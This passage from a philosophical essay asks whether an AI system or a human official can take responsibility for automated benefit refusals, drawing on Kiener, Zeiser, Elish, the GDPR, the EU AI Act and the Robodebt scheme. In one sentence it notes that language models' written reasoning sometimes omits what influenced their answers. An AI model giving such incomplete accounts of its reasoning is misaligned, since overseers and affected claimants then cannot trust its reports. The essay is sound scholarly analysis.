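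A more direct reply is that companies answer only through people. When a company apologises, somebody writes the apology, and when it reconsiders a decision, people do the thinking. This reply is partly wrong, as a panel of three tribunal members can show. Imagine a stricter benefit that requires a lasting condition, an inability to cook safely and no equipment that would solve the problem. The members vote on each requirement separately:

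| | Lasting condition? | Unable to cook safely? | No suitable equipment? | Own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Panel, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Award |

The panel awards the benefit although every member would have refused it. Pettit and List have proved more general results of this kind and conclude that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Any of the three members could defend the award at a hearing by going through the votes, but she would be defending the panel's judgement, not her own. An artifact such as a panel can therefore make a judgement of its own, which its members can defend or withdraw on its behalf. List acknowledges that a group may be able to respond to reasons only because its members can. He answers that what matters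 is whether the group as a whole responds, and that a machine could respond to reasons by some other means.

But the reply seems right about bearing a cost. Suppose that all the staff of a company leave and nobody owns it any more, while its software continues to trade, answer complaints and pay fines from the company's account. A court could take every penny and nobody would be worse off. The company would have paid for its mistakes, but it's hard to see who would mind having made them. When an ordinary company loses a case, its directors are embarrassed, its staff worry about their jobs and its shareholders lose money. People supply that part of corporate responsibility, and an AI system has no people inside it. List notes this difference himself: people make up a group, whereas they usually only design and operate a machine. (Whether those people could answer for the machine is a separate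 question.)

List could say that minding isn't necessary, since none of his three conditions mentions it. That may be true of being *held* responsible, but a person who takes responsibility for a refusal also exposes herself to regret if it was wrong. This is much of what the claimant finds missing when she says that nobody would be embarrassed. Some philosophers reject the comparison's starting point. List reports that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor collective agents can be morally responsible. Anyone who agrees with them can keep the third premise, but must then accept that an agency's official apology, taken as the agency's own act, is as empty as the system's.

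### Cannot now or cannot ever

The third premise is that an artifact "cannot" take responsibility, which could mean that no existing system can or that no system ever could. The evidence about yielding and unreliable reasons supports only the first claim, and only for some systems, since at least one of the models that Huang and Zhang tested already re-derives its answers when challenged. An artifact's lack of memory and money depends on how engineers build it and what it can legally own, and both could change without any discovery about minds.

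Sparrow's argument is good evidence that no existing system can face a consequence that matters to it, unless existing systems can suffer, which few people believe. To show that no machine ever could, he would also need to argue that machines will never be able to suffer, and he doesn't. Greco's argument covers all machines, but it relies on either the mistaken point about backups or the assumption that machines can't feel. The comparison with companies counts against the claim about all machines as far as authoring, defending and repairing are concerned, but it doesn't show that a thing with no people inside it could mind being wrong.

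The claimant needs only the weaker claim, because her letter comes from a system that exists now. But she may find it hard to tell when that claim stops being true. Sparrow says that a machine would have to express its suffering in a way that convinced us it was real. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about guilt and dread, so a system could write a moving apology whether or not it felt anything. The apology would be poor evidence of feeling, and there is no agreed test to use instead.

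If a system did come to care whether it was wrong, it might be able to take responsibility for refusing her claim. The agency would then have duties towards the system. It could wrong the system by blaming it for a well-judged refusal, and it would have to ask whether it was entitled to make the system decide thousands of claims a day without pay.

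## Whether a person can take responsibility for an artifact's judgement

Few agencies will wait for a system that cares whether it is wrong, because it is easier to find a person who will take responsibility for an existing system's decisions. According to the fourth premise, having a person take responsibility in this way cannot give the claimant the same reason to accept the refusal of her claim.

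In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias explained why finding such a person might be hard. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can control and predict its behaviour. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias argued that nobody may then have enough control to be fairly held responsible for what the machine does, and that the machine can't be responsible either. He called this a responsibility gap.

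Some philosophers think such gaps are rare. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on blame, cites Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, who argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover nearly all of them. If an agency switches on a system without testing it, we can blame the agency even though it couldn't have predicted any particular mistake. This seems right, but helps the claimant only if somebody was careless. If the agency tested a good system properly and the system still got her case wrong, she has nobody to blame. Blame also doesn't give her what she needs if the refusal was correct.

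### Volunteering to answer

In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposed that people can close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. Like Enoch, he thinks this can be a power similar to promising, but he bases it on what victims need. Someone involved with the system declares that she takes responsibility for the harm it did, and she then owes the victims an answer for it.

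Kiener tries to improve on a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015), who wanted senior commanders to give autonomous weapons a "blank check" by accepting in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If a commander did nothing wrong, her agreement doesn't make it fitting to blame her, and if she did something wrong, she deserves blame regardless. The law does punish some offences without fault, but these are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas the commander might be punished for a massacre. Kiener therefore limits the responsibility a person can take to answerability. Whoever takes it must explain what happened, and may also have to apologise and prevent it from happening again.

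Kiener borrows from David Owens's account of promising to show that people have this power. Owens thinks we have an interest in controlling what others owe us, and promises serve it because the person promised something can insist on it or waive it. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. If an official explains a mistake out of kindness, she can stop whenever she likes. If she owes the explanation, the claimant can demand it or release her, and so has some say in what happens next. A stranger's offer to answer would be useless or insulting, so only people involved in developing or using the system have the power.

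But they don't have to use it, so a gap may stay open. Kiener suggests making its use a condition of certain jobs. The agency could require the head of its benefits office to answer for every refusal the system issues.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), went further and argued that the usual problem is too many responsible people. He now thinks a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to treat this as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened, though it may be enough for him to say honestly that he did his best.

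Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both the engineer and the owner have to answer for it, as do the testers and regulators who contributed. The number of people involved doesn't excuse any of them, though those who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer for it.

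If Kiener is right, the claimant can question many people, but each answers only for their own contribution to the outcome. The engineer can explain how she trained the model, and the manager can explain why he bought it, but neither needs an opinion on whether the claimant can cook. Kiener's theory is also about harm. If the refusal was correct, there may be nothing to apologise for, yet the claimant still wants to know why she should accept it. To give her that reason, a person would have to take responsibility for the verdict itself.

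### Value judgements that belong to nobody

Jannik Zeiser's "Owning Decisions" (2024) describes a problem with decision-support tools, which analyse data to help a person decide. Even when that person is accountable for the decision, it can be hard to attribute the value judgements it reflects to anyone. Zeiser calls this a problem of "decision ownership".

For example, suppose the agency trains its system on 50,000 old decisions, and the system then usually fails claimants who need three rests while cooking and usually passes those who need five. No legislator chose this limit. The officials who made the old decisions disagreed with each other, and the engineers only wanted the system to fit the data. If an official signs a refusal on the system's advice, her manager can discipline her for it, but she may never have considered how many rests are reasonable.

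Zeiser thinks the problem can also arise, less obviously, when a tool only describes the facts. A system might make no recommendation and just report that the claimant has "moderate" difficulty standing. Most officials would then refuse the claim, but much of the judging lies in deciding where moderate ends and severe begins.

A tribunal member who learned her values from other people can still notice the limit she has been applying and decide whether to keep it. An official can do the same with the system's limit, and if she endorses it, the value judgement becomes hers too. This solves Zeiser's problem, as long as the official can find out what the limit is.

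### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that the person who makes the final decision often needs to know the system's reasons to be responsible for that decision. In their example, a hiring manager named Herbert uses a certified system that gives a low rank to April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. Herbert follows its advice, knowing that he is rejecting an applicant but with no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't morally responsible for discrimination, because people can be blamed for doing something only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it.

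In another version, Herbert thinks April is one of the best three applicants, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, such as people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Without knowing the system's reasons, he can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma in which the system's advice is pointless if Herbert agrees with it, and he can't use it responsibly if he disagrees.

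The first half of the dilemma seems too strong, since agreement from an independent source can give Herbert good reason to be more confident. He could also reasonably defer to a system with a better record than his own, as Raz would advise. But he could then defend only his policy of deferring. If April asked why she was unsuitable, he could point only to the system's test results, which would put him in the same position as the council official who relied on the unsigned letter.

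Giving Herbert a false explanation won't help, and language models' written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced their answers. But an official, like the cold judge, can check the stated reasons against the file and adopt them, whatever produced the system's recommendation. This makes the decision hers, but she has to read the file.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

For a person to own a judgement that a system has drafted, she needs to meet four conditions:

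1. **Power to differ.** She can reject the recommendation without being punished for it.
2. **Time.** She has long enough to consider the case.
3. **Information.** She can see the evidence, the reasons and any value judgement that the verdict depends on.
4. **Readiness to answer.** She will defend the verdict or withdraw it if the claimant challenges it.

An official doesn't need to have thought of the verdict first to take responsibility for it. A judge can take responsibility for a judgement that her assistant drafted, provided she considers the case and agrees with the draft. If an official meets all four conditions, she gives the claimant the same reason that the tribunal member would have given. The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that nobody could ever supply that reason. A defender might say that the judgement is then the official's and the system only advised her. That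 may be right, but an agency could still use the system to write its letters and give claimants the reason that the argument says they lack.

The official may have 200 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. At 250 words a minute, she can read 600 words in that time, which might cover the letter but not the medical history behind it.

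Suppose a proper review takes 24 minutes. Reviewing all 200 cases would then take 80 hours, a day's work for ten officials. If the official works alone, she can review 12 cases properly and glance at the other 188 for a minute each, which takes 476 minutes. She would sign all 200 decisions but take responsibility in substance for only the 12 she reviewed properly. If the system gets 5% of cases wrong, ten of that day's recommendations are mistaken, and 12 cases chosen at random would include an average of 0.6 of them. She could find more of the mistakes by choosing cases in which the system reports low confidence, but a claimant's case would then get only a glance if the system was confident in recommending refusal.

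She may also be less free to disagree than she appears. If the agency requires ten minutes of paperwork whenever she rejects a recommendation, each rejection takes up the time she would spend on about four other cases.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but the software let each participant choose from all six, or from only four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

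This suggests that people need at least one real alternative to feel responsible, and that an option to reject everything may not count as one. Participants used that option in fewer than 2% of decisions. But feeling responsible doesn't show that participants had any control over the outcome. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so even the people with six choices couldn't have prevented it. An agency might make its official feel responsible by giving her alternatives that make no difference.

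The experiment also shows why an agency might take away her alternatives. In the first nine emergencies, the software never removed the correct action. People with only one action available therefore chose correctly more often than anyone else, and also decided faster.

### Blame without control

An official who has no time to read the files will probably still get the blame when a refusal goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation that runs it.

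One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. She argues that people concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

The two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync*, with a total of 780 participants, suggest that ordinary people assign blame in a similar way. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the IT staff who designed it, a nurse and the hospital's board.

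The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements: the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The nurse's rating depended heavily on whether she had any oversight role, but hardly on whether she authorised decisions or could only intervene. The system's rating was about the same in all three.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, added two requirements that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system should respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person should understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed these requirements, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. The effects were modest, accounting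 for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

These results concern blame for a death, so they don't show whether anyone would accept a decision the nurse had authorised. But they suggest that people treat an overseer much the same whether or not anybody properly controls the system. Chen and colleagues' finding that even a brief human review makes a procedure seem fair also suggests this. An agency could therefore reassure the public with an official who owns almost none of her decisions, and leave her to take the blame for them.

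### Programmers, companies and states

Greco considers whether programmers, companies or the person whose case it is could take responsibility for the decisions instead of the official, and rejects all three.

The Comparative Law Review reports Greco's two objections to the idea that programmers could take responsibility for a program's judgements. First, complex software is written by teams whose members come and go, so probably nobody understands the whole program, and a program that learns may surprise even the people who wrote it. Second, a programmer who did understand and control everything would in effect judge every case in the country. Greco thinks this would give one person far too much power, and that the programmer couldn't be the "natural judge" whom many constitutions guarantee.

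His first objection is compatible with Kiener's suggestion that a programmer can volunteer to answer for harm. But it shows why she can't take responsibility for the decision to refuse the claimant. She wrote her part of the program before the claim existed and has never seen the file.

The supplier is no better a candidate, although it can promise to compensate everyone its system wrongs. Even if companies can take responsibility for what they do, this one only sold a system that met the agency's specifications. To defend the refusal at a hearing, it would have to send someone who had studied the case, and the agency could have given that work to one of its own officials. The supplier would also have a commercial motive not to admit a mistake that other customers might ask about.

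The state can pay the claimant, reopen her case and change the law. Greco's objection that the state's power comes from responsible individuals was too broad for routine tax bills, but it has some force here. A minister who says she takes responsibility for the month's refusals hasn't considered any of them. She can take responsibility for the decision to use the system, and perhaps for the limit on how many rests are reasonable, but not for the judgement that this claimant falls within that limit.

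The state could, however, promise every claimant who objects that a person will take responsibility for the decision. Suppose one in ten of the 200 people objects. Reviewing 20 cases for 24 minutes each takes 480 minutes, or one official's working day. This is a better use of her time than signing all 200 letters, because the argument implies that she is needed for the people who would otherwise go on disputing. But some claimants will be too ill or discouraged to object, and she may be reluctant to reverse a decision that the agency has already issued. She would also have to be free to reach the opposite verdict.

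### Parties who prefer the machine

A member of a persecuted minority might see a robot judge as the only hope of an impartial decision. Greco asks whether we can deny people that hope when the alternative is discrimination by a human. He replies that consent given under those conditions is in effect extorted, and that any justification for the robot judge is closer to necessity than to consent. We may have to accept it as a plan B, with resignation and sadness, but he thinks we shouldn't make it an institution, because we might then lose sight of plan A, fair human judges.

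Someone whose case comes up next month may reasonably say that she can't wait for plan A. Greco's reply also works badly for parties who have good alternatives. If two building firms choose an automated arbitrator because it is cheap, nobody has extorted their consent.

Consent can give people a reason to accept a decision, since someone who agreed to abide by the result would break her word if she kept disputing it. That reason comes from her promise and doesn't depend on a judge taking responsibility. So consent doesn't count against the fourth premise, though it can replace what the premise says is missing. The benefit claimant has no such reason, because nobody asked her which kind of judge she wanted.

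### What the rules require

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties have to agree to use it. The system analyses their submissions and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The parties have therefore consented to the process, and there is a person who can take responsibility for the decision. But part of the appeal is that the arbitrator spends less time on each case, and if she saves that time by reading less of the file, her claim to take responsibility for the award is weaker.

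The judiciary of England and Wales published guidance on AI in December 2023 and has since revised it. It tells judges, including tribunal members, that they are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". It advises them not to use AI for legal analysis. But it says that judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so the losing party may never learn that AI helped to draft it. The guidance makes clear that the judge must answer for the judgment, but it can't ensure that the judge has considered the case properly.

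Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In guidelines from 2018, European data-protection regulators said that organisations can't avoid the article by inventing human involvement. A human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

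The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, having an official spend 2.4 minutes on each case might not be enough to take the agency's decisions outside Article 22. But the article doesn't rule out robot judges for ever. Florio, writing in the Comparative Law Review, agrees with Greco that it poses no insurmountable obstacle to them.

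The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they help courts apply the law to facts, or if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output and override it, though legislators have postponed this and the other duties that come with the classification until December 2027. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, final decision-making in the courts must remain "a human-driven activity".

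| | Power to differ | Time | Information | Readiness to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English judicial guidance | The judge decides | No minimum | The judge must check what the AI produces | The judge is personally responsible |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | The reviewer can change the decision | No minimum | The reviewer should consider all the relevant data | People can contest many automated decisions |
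| EU AI Act | The overseer can override the system | No minimum | The overseer can interpret the output | The organisation must explain the system's role on request |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a person to spend on a case. The regulators' reading of the GDPR comes closest, because it requires the person to consider all the relevant data, and nobody can do that for a disability claim in 2.4 minutes. An agency could more easily satisfy the AI Act on paper by training its official and giving her a button to override the system, then sending her 200 cases a day. The duty to explain falls on the organisation, which might send the claimant an accurate account of how the system works without anyone defending the refusal.

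### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme took her annual income from tax records, divided it evenly between 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the calculation assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 from the government.

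Officials used to investigate such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government expected people to prove that the averages were wrong, sometimes years after they had left the job. If they didn't, the system could use the averages to calculate a debt. The early letters left out the telephone number of the team handling these cases.

The Commission could identify people responsible for the scheme, so the problem was not a responsibility gap. It criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way didn't comply with the law. But often nobody had decided that a particular person owed the money. One minister, Stuart Robert, answered for the debts publicly without endorsing them. He told the Commission that he had defended the scheme despite private misgivings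 because cabinet solidarity required it. The Commission rejected this as an excuse for saying things he knew to be untrue.

How much someone earned in a fortnight is a question of fact, so most of the individual debts took little judgement. But it took judgement to decide whether an average was good enough evidence to demand money from people who were often poor. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in one case that an average was not enough, and gave his reasons. The government did not appeal to a higher tribunal, where it could have defended its method and the decision would have been public. It went on using the averages until late 2019.

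Many people paid what the letters demanded without necessarily accepting that they owed it. Some didn't know how the government had calculated the debt, and others had lost the payslips that would have disproved it. An official who had to put her own name to one of these debts and had half an hour to look into it could have phoned the employer and asked when the woman stopped working there.
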